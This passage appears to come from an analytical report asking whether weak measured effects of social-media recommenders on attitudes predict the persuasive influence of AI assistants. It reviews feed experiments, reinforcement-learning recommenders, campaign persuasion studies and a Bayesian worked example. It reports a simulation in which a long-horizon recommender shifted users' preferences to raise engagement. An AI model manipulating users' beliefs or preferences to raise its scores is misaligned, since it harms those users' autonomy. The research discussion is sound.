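A ranking score can affect users' attitudes even if it doesn't measure them. X's own algorithm shifted opinions in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, so whatever X was optimizing in 2023 was evidently correlated with political content in a way that could change users' opinions.

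Assistants trained on user approval partly share this limit, because a thumbs-up doesn't measure whether the user has changed her mind. Approval and influence may still be related, depending on the training. A request to argue for a position temporarily removes the limit, because the assistant then tries to change attitudes in its next reply, even though its training objective is the same.

### A short horizon

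A typical engagement model learns from records of each item shown to a user and whether the user clicked on it. Suppose a video on Monday gets someone interested in chess, and on Thursday she clicks on a chess video as a result. In the training data, that click counts only toward Thursday's video, so training on it doesn't make the system more likely to show videos like Monday's.

Reinforcement learning can remove this limit. Instead of predicting one response, developers train the system to maximize a return, the sum of the rewards that follow a choice:

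*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ is the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A training method called REINFORCE makes each choice more or less likely according to the discounted rewards that came after it, so a video recommended on Monday can now get credit for a click on Thursday.

γ determines how much later clicks count. In the invented example of videos A and B, showing B loses 0.02 expected clicks immediately and gains 0.001 on each of the next thirty videos. With γ at 0.99, those later gains are worth about 0.026 clicks, so the system shows B and changes the user. With γ at 0.9, they are worth only about 0.009, so the system shows A even though it also counts later rewards.

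Some recommenders have for years taken into account the long-term effects of what they show people. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send to people's phones. The previous system predicted how likely someone was to click on a notification, or to have a meaningful interaction because of it, and sent those with high scores. It missed effects that appeared long after the decision or that nobody could trace to a single notification.

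The replacement learned to estimate the long-term value of sending or dropping each notification, and sent it when sending was better by a large enough margin. Facebook rewarded the system for user activity and penalized it for every notification sent. In a live test, it matched the old system at first, then overtook it as Facebook retrained it each day on the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions. A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages, trained on several weeks of data at a time, increased their daily, weekly and monthly activity without lowering the click rate.

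Facebook's earlier system, which was closer to myopic, did worse than the new one, which partly answers Flodorner's doubt about whether a myopic algorithm would have done as well. But the new system also had different rewards, a penalty for sending, and daily retraining on its own decisions, so the longer horizon may explain only part of the improvement.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar recommender at YouTube, which was trained with REINFORCE, chose among roughly a million videos and was tested live on viewing time. Carroll and colleagues credit work by YouTube, Meta and others with significant gains in real-world performance. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) used reinforcement learning to get users to come back.

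Reinforcement learning has an advantage over a simpler score only if today's choices affect the situation the system faces later. Facebook's engineers built a tool to check for this before training. If the data on a user's current state did not help predict her next state, the problem was not sequential, and a simpler method would do as well. The gains at Facebook therefore suggest that notifications have delayed effects on people, but these effects could be trivial. For example, someone who has just had five notifications may ignore the sixth, and a system can learn to wait without changing what she wants.

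Recommender systems also still optimize over fairly short periods. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), for example, maximizes the return over a session, so training doesn't directly reward what the user does next month.

Longer horizons are harder partly for statistical reasons. The system in that paper learns from records of an earlier system's choices, so it has to correct for the difference between the two. For each choice in a sequence, it divides the new system's probability of making that choice by the old system's, then multiplies these ratios to get the sequence's weight. If the new system is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the sequence gets a weight of 1,024. A few unusual sequences can then dominate the estimate, and the problem gets worse with every extra step. Groff's point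 that noise would hide any gain from changing users therefore applies more strongly when the gain takes months to appear.

Carroll and colleagues simulated what a recommender with a longer horizon could do if these difficulties were overcome. Each simulated user had a preference, represented as a direction, and drifted towards preferences that she expected the recommender to serve well. The researchers made users with certain preferences more predictable, and so easier to engage. They then trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over the whole interaction.

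The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one (7.49 compared with 5.71) by moving users' preferences far from where they started and concentrating them in one small region. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same choices by users' starting preferences, the long-horizon recommender's total was about zero (-0.08), compared with 1.99 for the myopic one. When they penalized such shifts, the long-horizon recommender scored 6.21 by users' starting preferences, but its engagement fell to 5.28, below that of the myopic one.

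The myopic recommender, which had a short horizon, still shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. But Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that this won't be true of all real settings.

It is therefore doubtful how much a short horizon explains the small effects measured for recommenders. Facebook and YouTube were using reinforcement learning in some of their products before most of the experiments on their users. If those systems were still running during the experiments, some of the small effects came from recommenders that were not strictly myopic. Outsiders don't know how large a part these systems played, and the companies have not reported whether users' attitudes or tastes changed.

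Today's assistants are in a similar position. When people rate single replies, training doesn't reward a reply for its effect on what the user does next week. But developers can also score whole conversations, or whether the user returns, and this is no harder for an assistant than for a feed.

### A crude model of the user

Knowing what someone will watch is different from knowing what would change her mind. To know what would change her mind, a system would ideally know what she believes, why she believes it and which objections she takes seriously. Recommenders mostly have records of behaviour. At a 2025 AI Engineer conference, a YouTube engineer said the company recommends videos using a person's age, gender and location, the last hundred videos she watched, how deeply she engaged with them, her comments and her subscriptions.

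A viewing history contains a lot of information and is crude only for some purposes. A hundred videos may show that someone opposes a higher minimum wage, but they will rarely show whether she is worried about small businesses, prices or her own job. An argument that addresses one of these worries may be useless against the others.

The evidence that this limit matters is weaker than the evidence that the choice of score does. Piccardi and colleagues' extension flagged posts by the same rule for everyone and still moved people's feelings by about 2 points. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, one feed added news matched to each user's interests, while another promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones by the same standard for everyone. Their effects were almost identical, at 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations. This isn't a clean test of personalization, because the two feeds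 also differed in content, and matching news to someone's interests is very different from matching an argument to her reasons. But these experiments give no sign that a better model of the user would have produced larger effects.

The formula suggests that this is because a better model of the user helps a recommender predict her engagement more accurately, which adds little persuasion as long as ρ is small. Detailed knowledge of a user would matter much more to a system that was scored on changing her mind, or instructed to do so.

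User models are also becoming less crude. According to AI Engineer's summary of the same talk, YouTube has adapted Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, into a "Large Recommender Model" that serves as the starting point for smaller models that find and rank videos. Such a model could in principle infer much more from a user's comments than older systems could, but it would still have to act on those inferences by choosing a video.

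An assistant can ask someone why she opposes a higher minimum wage instead of guessing from her viewing history. She may also explain without being asked, and correct the assistant when it misunderstands. The experiments on dialogue address whether this makes the assistant more persuasive. Either way, results from systems that had only people's clicks are weak evidence of what a system could do with their reasons.

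The table compares feeds with present assistants and with assistants that developers might train over weeks or months of use.

| Feature | Feeds | Today's assistants | Possible long-horizon assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inventory | Yes, at the moment of ranking. Creators change it over time. | No. They write each reply. | No. They could also write replies that build on one another over weeks. |
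| Score not about attitudes | Mostly. Engagement seems weakly related to persuasion, though X's feed moved opinions in 2023. | Partly. Approval doesn't measure attitude change, but a user or operator can ask for persuasion. | Uncertain. Training would reward any change in the user that raised later scores. |
| Short horizon | Often. Some systems count rewards over a session or several weeks. | Mostly, where people rate single replies. | No, by definition. |
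| Crude model of the user | Yes for beliefs and reasons, less so for viewing habits. | Less crude, if the user explains herself. | Probably much less crude, if the assistant keeps a record of past conversations. |

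## How much of the small effect comes from people being hard to influence?

Premise 3 is most plausible if people's resistance to influence kept the effects of recommenders small. People can resist by ignoring most of what reaches them, discounting sources they distrust, hearing the other side from someone else, or holding some attitudes too firmly for any message to change.

Political campaigns can help separate this resistance from the limits of recommenders. A campaign writes its own messages, aims for votes rather than clicks, and can send someone to argue its case in person. If campaigns barely influence people either, then the small effects of recommenders probably don't come mainly from the fact that they can only choose from existing content and rank it by a score that ignores attitudes.

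### Campaigns before a general election

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In each, a real campaign or interest group tried to persuade some voters but not others. In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a US general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a confidence interval from -0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that a campaign persuades about one in 800 voters it contacts.

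The earlier experiments covered mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, television and online ads, but their estimates for personal contact were imprecise. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, a national canvassing organization, during elections in 2015 and 2016. Canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they planned to vote for, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. In most of the studies, a comparison group had a placebo conversation instead. Across the old and new studies, personal contact close to a general election changed vote choice by 0.58 points, with an interval from -0.50 to 1.66. Talking to people face to face about a concern they had named themselves therefore had no detectable effect on average, which suggests that dialogue alone doesn't overcome this kind of resistance.

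The same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, so its canvassers weren't simply bad at persuading voters.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference mainly to party. In a general election, voters know which candidate belongs to their party, and most already agree with that party on the issues they care about. They have also had months of news coverage, so a canvasser can tell them little they haven't already heard. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters have to decide on other grounds.

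How easily people are influenced also depends on timing. In late August 2016, Working America's conversations raised support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio by about 6 points. By election day, that effect had disappeared among the same voters, and conversations in the last weeks of the campaign had no detectable effect even at first. An earlier television campaign for Rick Perry, then running for governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points, but the gain vanished within a week. People can evidently change their minds about a candidate when few others are talking about the race, but they tend to return to their original views once they hear the news and the other side's arguments.

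### Advertisements that people did watch

Much campaign mail is presumably thrown away unread, so its effect could be small even if people don't resist the message. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, removed this possibility by showing people advertisements in a survey. Over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments with a total of 34,000 people. Some participants watched one or two campaign advertisements, while others watched one for car insurance.

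On average, an advertisement moved people's opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect on how people intended to vote was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In the groups that saw a campaign advertisement, 91 to 96% of participants remembered seeing one, according to the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. Inattention therefore can't account for the small effects.

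Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, and attacks worked about as well as promotion, so the small average did not come from large effects in opposite directions cancelling out.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed a larger archive of 617 advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. In the 2020 presidential race, the average advertisement changed vote choice by 0.8 percentage points immediately afterwards. In races for lower offices, where voters usually know less about the candidates, the average was 1.2 points in 2020 and 2.3 points in 2018. Hewitt and colleagues expect the effects to be much smaller outside a survey.

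They also estimated how much the true effects varied between advertisements, because this variation determines how much a campaign could gain by finding the best one. The standard deviation was 0.3 points in the presidential race and 1.5 points in the 2018 races. By the selection formula from the previous section, a campaign that could identify the best of ten typical advertisements would gain about 1.3 points in the presidential race and 4.6 in the 2018 races. An optimizer can therefore gain little when attitudes are firm, but considerably more when they aren't. These figures come from advertisements that people wrote for particular elections, so a better writer could exceed them.

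A single advertisement might have a negligible effect even if a whole campaign had a large one. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined effect of political advertisements by removing all of them from the feeds of some of its 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of Donald Trump, and the confidence intervals excluded effects on polarization larger than 0.043 standard deviations.

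This null result is weaker evidence that people are hard to influence than it looks, because the campaigns made little attempt to change minds. They showed presidential advertisements mostly to their own supporters, and Allcott and colleagues report that 46% of the ones shown to the Facebook control group were for fundraising, while only 26% were for persuasion. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) did test persuasive digital advertisements in the field, showing them more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

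### Leaving the platform altogether

Experiments that paid people to leave social media provide another test, because leaving removes friends' posts, groups, news and advertisements as well as the ranking algorithm. If losing all of these hardly changes people's attitudes, the algorithm is unlikely to have been changing those attitudes much.

For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for money. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay away for only the first week, leaving five weeks in which to compare the groups.

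Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030. Neither result met the preset significance threshold, which accounted for testing many outcomes. The confidence interval for Facebook ran from almost exactly zero to a reduction of 0.062. The intervals for issue polarization excluded effects larger than 0.04 in either direction.

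Other outcomes did change. People who left Facebook scored 0.167 standard deviations lower on political participation, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They also knew less about recent news. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced Trump's vote. The estimated effect was equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden, though it narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance.

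These results agree with the Meta experiment on chronological feeds, which also found no detectable effect on polarization. The agreement is useful because each experiment addresses a weakness in the other. Leaving removes both the algorithm and friends' posts, so its effect could be near zero if the two influenced polarization in opposite directions. The chronological feed changed the algorithm but kept the friends.

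But the comparison can't show that people resisted what they saw on Facebook. If most of the same information still reached those who left, their attitudes would have stayed much the same however easy they were to influence. Their friends stayed on the platform and could pass on what they had read there. News organizations presumably still chose stories partly with social media in mind. People who left Facebook also spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps, many of which have their own algorithms. They reported getting political information only about one time fewer per week than the control group's average of 26.

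An earlier experiment supports this interpretation. Before the 2018 midterm elections, leaving Facebook reduced polarization on issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been smaller in 2020 because people get political information from so many other sources during a presidential election. Both experiments on leaving Facebook, like the experiments on feeds, could miss effects that build up slowly or that depend on everyone leaving at once.

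### Mercier's account of resistance

The cognitive psychologist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that mass persuasion so often fails because people have mechanisms of "open vigilance", which use cues about a message and its source to guard against harmful beliefs while still letting in good evidence. He attributes the spread of wild rumours and the purchase of quack medicine to faults in these mechanisms, which usually work, rather than to general gullibility. He supports the argument with psychological experiments and historical failures of persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to the summary of his talk at the University of New England.

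Mercier thinks people reject ideas that conflict with what they already believe unless they have the right cues to accept them, namely long-standing trust, proven expertise and sound arguments. A campaign leaflet provides few of these, but an assistant that has answered someone's questions correctly for a year may provide all three. Mercier's account therefore gives the optimists less support than it first appears to.

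Mercier himself raises a further difficulty, according to Harkness's (2020) review of the book. People's intuitions about whom to trust evolved among acquaintances who met face to face over long periods and could check new ideas against their own experience. Scientific claims usually come from strangers or institutions and often seem implausible. People then have to judge whether the argument sounds right, and a fluent system may be good at producing arguments that sound right. The reviewer at Traditions of Conflict thinks Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation can work.

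### Attitudes that do move

Kalla and Broockman's own results count against a general limit on persuasion. In votes on ballot measures, where people decide on a policy and the options carry no party label, campaign contact changed votes by an average of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). That is about 25 times their estimate for general elections. The average for primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but the evidence is weaker because the interval ran from -1.4 to 10.4.

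In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers discussed the presidential and Senate races with voters, then left leaflets about the races for governor and the state's Supreme Court. The conversations had no detectable effect on support for the candidates they covered, but the leaflets raised support for the organization's candidate for the court, a nonpartisan race, by 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly 9 points. That estimate is imprecise, and some people may still have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey. If the estimate is roughly right, though, a leaflet about a little-known judge had a larger effect than a conversation about well-known politicians.

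These results suggest a distinction between firm and loose attitudes. An attitude is firm if someone has already heard most of the relevant arguments and has a strong cue, such as party membership, that settles the matter. It is loose if she knows little about the subject and has no such cue. Opinions on an unfamiliar policy are usually loose. A preference between two unfamiliar vacuum cleaners is presumably looser still, although none of these experiments tested choices between products. The experiment on X fits this distinction, since switching the algorithm on changed opinions about recent events but not partisanship.

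Even in a general election, new information can sometimes change a vote. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights organization surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it. Many of them didn't realize that the Republican senator did not consistently share their view. The organization then wrote to them about his record, and support for its preferred candidate rose by 3.9 points. Kalla and Broockman consider such cases rare, partly because most people don't answer surveys, so campaigns seldom know which voters have a reason to change their minds.

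Longer doorstep conversations have also changed attitudes most people would expect to be firm. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla describe an experiment in Miami in which canvassers talked to voters about transgender people for about ten minutes. The canvassers encouraged people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, rather than presenting a case. Voters who had this conversation were less prejudiced than those who had talked about something else, and the difference lasted at least three months. Kalla and Broockman cite this experiment as an exception to the usual stability of public opinion.

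In their later experiment on attitudes to unauthorized immigrants, published in 2020, canvassers who used only arguments had no detectable effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging them, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted for at least four months. The effect is modest, even smaller than that of X's algorithm, but it shows that a single conversation can change attitudes on a contested subject for months. It also suggests that how people talk with each other can matter more than the arguments they use. However, the canvassers were human, and people may care less about being heard by a machine.

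### Which kinds of resistance would protect people from an assistant?

People with firm attitudes would probably resist an assistant much as they resist a campaign. Mail, television and face-to-face conversation all had average effects near zero on votes when campaigns used them close to a general election, so another medium is unlikely to change votes much more. For party loyalty, people's resistance to influence may explain most of why recommenders have such a small effect. It can't explain all of the results on polarization, because Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings about the other party just by re-ranking posts.

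This partly supports premise 3, but it also makes the evidence from recommender systems less informative. Many of the feed experiments measured polarization or partisanship, and hardly any medium changes those quickly.

Opposing messages protect people only on subjects where someone supplies them. An assistant that favoured one presidential candidate would compete with the news, the other campaign and the user's friends, as Working America's canvassers did. But nobody runs a campaign against an assistant's advice about whether to leave a job or which laptop to buy. The effect of such advice might still fade as the user forgets it, but the user would hear fewer opposing messages that could reverse it.

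Being able to check a claim would also make people harder to influence. A user can compare what an assistant says about her workplace with what she sees there every day. When it explains a drug interaction or a tax rule, she has much less to check it against, and that may be why she asked.

Other kinds of resistance depend on the source being easy to ignore or distrust. People can throw away a leaflet or scroll past an advertisement, but someone who asks an assistant a question usually wants to read the answer. Voters know that a campaign wants their vote, whereas an assistant has no equally obvious motive. A user with some reason to suspect one could still discount what the assistant told her.

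Most of these experiments also tested one brief contact or a few weeks of advertising from a sender that knew little about the recipient. The group in Oregon had to survey people to find those with a reason to change their minds, whereas an assistant's users often volunteer such information.

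## How much can one kind of system tell us about another?

The small effects of recommenders are evidence about assistants to the extent that the causes of those small effects also limit assistants. One possible cause is people's resistance to influence, which probably limits assistants too. Another is that recommenders can only select existing posts, whereas assistants can write new text. The feed experiments measured how much people changed but mostly did not establish why they changed so little. Anyone who uses the results to predict assistants' influence is therefore assuming a cause, even if they don't state it.

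### When a result carries over

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to apply a trial to people who weren't in it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose result researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the effect at each age in Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's mix of ages:

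effect in New York = Σ (effect at age *z* in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged *z*)

The same calculation applies to attitudes. Suppose, for illustration, that feeds and assistants both move a weakly held attitude by 2 points on a 100-point scale and a firmly held one by 0.1. If 90% of the questions in feed experiments concern firmly held attitudes, the average effect is 0.29 points. If only 20% of what people discuss with assistants concerns such attitudes, the average there is 1.62 points, more than five times as large. So an optimist could be right that human resistance explains all the small effects measured so far and still underestimate the influence of assistants, because people bring them different subjects.

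Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and that the two cities differ in language skills. If New Yorkers acquire these skills younger, and the cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If the difference arises because New Yorkers are older, the result may need adjusting. The data can look identical in both cases, so the researchers can't tell whether to adjust the result unless they know what caused the difference. Likewise, the feed experiments could have produced much the same results either because people resisted influence or because ranking was a weak tool.

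Going from feeds to assistants changes the treatment more than it changes the population. Pearl and Bareinboim regard predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from trials of another as a special case of the same problem. They also remark that researchers would rather list threats to a generalization than state the assumptions that would justify it, because listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism. A critic of premise 3 can easily list differences between a chatbot and a feed, but a difference matters only if it affects how much the system changes people.

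A closer similarity doesn't always make an analogy stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like Mars today than Mars 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so the microbes are better evidence for life on early Mars, even though it was less like Antarctica. Recommenders and assistants are similar in that companies train both to raise scores based on human reactions. If this training affects influence at all, it probably increases it, so it probably doesn't explain why the effects of feeds were small.

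Insisting on a known cause may be too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning, as it did electricity. He knew of no causal link between those properties and this one, but his inference was reasonable because lightning and electricity had agreed in every respect he could compare. Recommenders and assistants, by contrast, already differ in several respects that could plausibly matter. Franklin also offered his inference as a reason to do the experiment.

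### An example with numbers

A calculation can show how much the weak record should change someone's mind. All the numbers in it are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. It starts with three hypotheses:

- People resist influence, whatever the tool (prior probability 0.3).
- Ranking is a weak tool, but a better one could move people (0.4).
- Feeds do move people strongly, and the experiments mostly missed it (0.3).

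A weak record is likely if people resist or if ranking is weak (say 0.9 in each case) and unlikely if feeds are strong (say 0.2). Using Bayes' theorem, we multiply each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.27, 0.36 and 0.06, then divide each product by their total, 0.69. The table shows the results, along with those of a direct test described below.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a weak record | After the record | Chance of the direct test's result | After both | Chance that assistants have a strong influence |
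|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People resist | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Ranking is weak | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Feeds are strong | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

Multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the figure in the last column and adding the results gives the estimated chance that assistants will have a strong influence. That chance is 47% before taking the record into account and 37% after. The optimists are therefore right that the record supports their view, but it is far from settling the question.

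The evidence from recommender systems counts for less if one thinks a system without the limits of ranking would probably have strong influence. If the chance of strong influence when ranking is weak is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the estimate starts at 59% and falls only to 53%.

The fall is small because the record is equally likely whether people resist or ranking is weak, so the odds between those two hypotheses stay at 3 to 4. The record only makes it less likely that feeds are strong. Even if it ruled out strong feeds completely, the estimate would fall only to 33%, so further experiments that confirmed the small effects of feeds couldn't take it any lower.

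A direct test can be more informative. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to discuss a subject with an assistant or to browse a ranked list of existing material about it, and only the conversation changes their attitudes. That result is unlikely if people resist (0.1), likely if ranking is weak (0.7), and fairly unlikely if feeds are strong (0.3), because the list should then have changed attitudes too. It brings the estimate back to about 48%, close to its value before the evidence from feeds. In the version with 0.8, it raises the estimate to 74%.

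A test without the ranked list would be less informative. For example, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compares a persuasive chatbot with a control condition and reports shifts in moral judgment that lasted 14 days. Such a result is evidence against a general resistance to influence, but it can't distinguish the hypothesis that ranking is weak from the hypothesis that feeds are strong.

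The calculation assumes that the direct test and the later influence of assistants are independent given the hypothesis, so someone who already knew that ranking was weak wouldn't expect any more influence from assistants in everyday use after seeing a conversation change people's attitudes. That seems too strict. If the test raised her estimate for that case from 0.5 to 0.6, the final estimate would be 57% instead of 48%. The calculation also treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, although resistance and the limits of ranking probably both contributed to the small measured effects, in proportions that vary with the subject.

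Some of the inputs matter much more than others:

- **The chance of strong influence if ranking is weak.** Changing this from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the final estimate from 23% to 74%. Feed experiments provide almost no evidence about it.
- **The priors for resistance and weak ranking.** Moving 0.2 of prior probability from one to the other, in either direction, gives estimates between 27% and 47% after the record. After the direct test, the range is only 43% to 50%, so people who start out disagreeing about resistance should end up fairly close.
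- **The chance of a weak record if feeds are strong.** Someone who thinks that short experiments often miss slow effects might raise this from 0.2 to 0.5. The estimate after the record is then 42% instead of 37%.

Two people could therefore agree on every feed experiment and still disagree widely about assistants, because they disagree about what a system could do if it weren't limited to ranking.

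### Feeds as a warning

People who worry about AI also reason from feeds to assistants, but they reach the opposite conclusion. Russell used the damage he attributed to simple algorithms to argue about what an intelligent one might do. Tristan Harris calls social media our "first contact with AI", according to *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma* (2023), and blames its unintended consequences on the seemingly harmless aim of maximizing engagement.

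Like the optimists' argument, this one holds only if whatever caused the effects of feeds is also present in conversational AI. If feeds did harm because companies optimized them for engagement, the warning applies to any assistant trained the same way. The warning applies much less to a private conversation with a chatbot if the harm came from people performing for an audience and competing for its attention.

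An article by the German broadcaster DW suggests, more specifically, that personalization and optimization could lead from information bubbles to "explanation bubbles", in which an assistant explains the world differently to each user. Assistants could certainly do this. But the article treats information bubbles as an established problem, and when Liu and colleagues gave people slanted recommendations, the participants' opinions rarely changed. Explanation bubbles might still have large effects, but the argument for that has to rest on how explanations affect people.

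The worked example also limits what either side can claim. Suppose the experiments had found that feeds influence people strongly. That result has a probability of 0.1 if people resist, 0.1 if ranking is weak and 0.8 if feeds are strong, and would have raised the estimate for assistants from 47% to 69%. A pessimist would surely have welcomed this as support, so he must accept that the weak effects they did find count against him, because an estimate that would rise on one result has to fall on the other. (The estimates after each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result, average to the original estimate: 0.69 × 37% + 0.31 × 69% = 47%.) Likewise, an optimist who would have dismissed strong effects of feeds as irrelevant to chatbots can't count weak ones in his favour.

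The more the two systems have in common, the further the estimate moves. Suppose that feeds, if they influence people strongly, do so mainly by showing them what their friends think. The chance that assistants have strong influence, given that feeds do, might then be 0.4 instead of 0.8. The estimate would start at 35%, rise to 38% if the record showed strong effects from feeds, and fall to 33% if it showed weak ones, so evidence about feeds would matter little.

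Some advice based on the experience of social media doesn't depend on this inference. An essay in Fortune (2025) urges parents to have children write before they prompt a chatbot, and to ask where its answers come from. Those habits take little effort and would be useful even if assistants had no more influence than feeds.

### Earlier fears about new media

Optimists can also argue from the long history of new media that people feared each one and few of the fears came true, so fears about AI will probably turn out the same way. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes many of these episodes. In the eighteenth century, people worried about reading mania. In 1941, the American pediatrician Mary Preston concluded from a study of hundreds of children that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954, the psychiatrist Fredric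 Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them. Fears about television, video games and social media followed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds magazines, which critics accused of rotting readers' brains.

This history should make people suspicious of alarm that rests only on novelty, but it doesn't establish that the fears were false. Orben argues that evidence never calmed the public in these cases, and that people moved on to worrying about the next technology. During the panic over television, a US task force named violent programmes as a major contributor to violent behaviour, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. A fear can fade without anyone having settled whether it was justified. There is also selection bias, because people tend to reserve the word "panic"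 for fears they now think were mistaken.

Many of the fears were also about harms other than changes in people's desires or beliefs. Preston worried about children's nerves, health and sleep, and Wertham about delinquency. Even if both were completely wrong, radio and comics might still have changed what people wanted or believed.

The argument's strength depends heavily on which earlier cases count as comparable. Laplace's rule of succession, which applies when someone starts with no idea how often a thing happens, illustrates this. If the thing has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next case at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the fears about novels, radio, comics, television, video games and social media all proved false, the chance that the next fear comes true is 1 in 8. But if only media that write a separate reply to each user are comparable, there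 are no earlier cases, and the rule gives 1 in 2 simply because it has no evidence to work from.

An optimist who has already used the feed experiments should also leave social media off the list to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Removing it changes the rule's estimate only slightly, from 1 in 8 to 1 in 7, but the list then lacks the case most like AI.

Older media can provide evidence of resistance that feeds can't, because novelists, broadcasters and advertisers, like political campaigns, wrote their own material. If they failed to change people much, that would suggest that people resist influence. If that failure is twice as likely when people resist as it is under either of the other hypotheses, the estimate in the worked example falls from 37% to 29%, nearly as large a drop as the feed experiments produced. That ratio may be too high, however, because a broadcast is the same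 for everyone and can't answer a listener's objections, so it may have failed for a reason that doesn't apply to assistants.

The measured effects of earlier media make a better comparison than the fears about them. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of advertising in which a 1% increase in a brand's ad spending typically raised its sales by about 0.1%. They also cite an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. If an assistant is one more channel for messages like these, Simon and Altay are right to expect little influence from it.

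But Simon and Altay also describe a very effective kind of influence. People accept counterintuitive facts about physics and the formation of continents because they trust scientists, and they quickly believed the news that Russia had attacked Ukraine because they trusted journalists. As in Mercier's account, this trust comes largely from a source's record of competence and reliability, which an assistant can also build. On that comparison, the optimists' own evidence predicts that assistants will have considerable influence, at least on factual questions where a user has no firm view.

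*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) points out another reason AI doesn't fit the list well. In a classic moral panic, outsiders such as campaigners and newspapers raise the alarm, but the most prominent warnings of AI catastrophe come from the heads, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build it. The paper regards these warnings as marketing, because saying a product could destroy civilization implies that it is powerful. Another possibility is that people who build a technology know more about it than Preston knew about radio. Either way, the record of outsiders' fears is a poor guide to how often insiders' fears come true, and most of the insiders' warnings are about catastrophe rather than persuasion.

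Orben herself only partly supports the optimists. She thinks each new technology has more in common with its predecessors than people first suppose, and she wants researchers to build on earlier work instead of starting again. But she warns that the past is often too different from the future to predict the effects of new technologies accurately. She recommends studying the use that sets a technology apart, which for assistants is conversation, and the mechanism by which it might affect people.

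Comparisons with older media matter most while direct evidence is missing. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, partly because nobody had yet shown that generative AI would make content more persuasive, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*. Researchers have since tested this directly by having people talk with an AI system and measuring whether their attitudes change.

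## What changes when a conversation replaces a ranked list or a fixed message?

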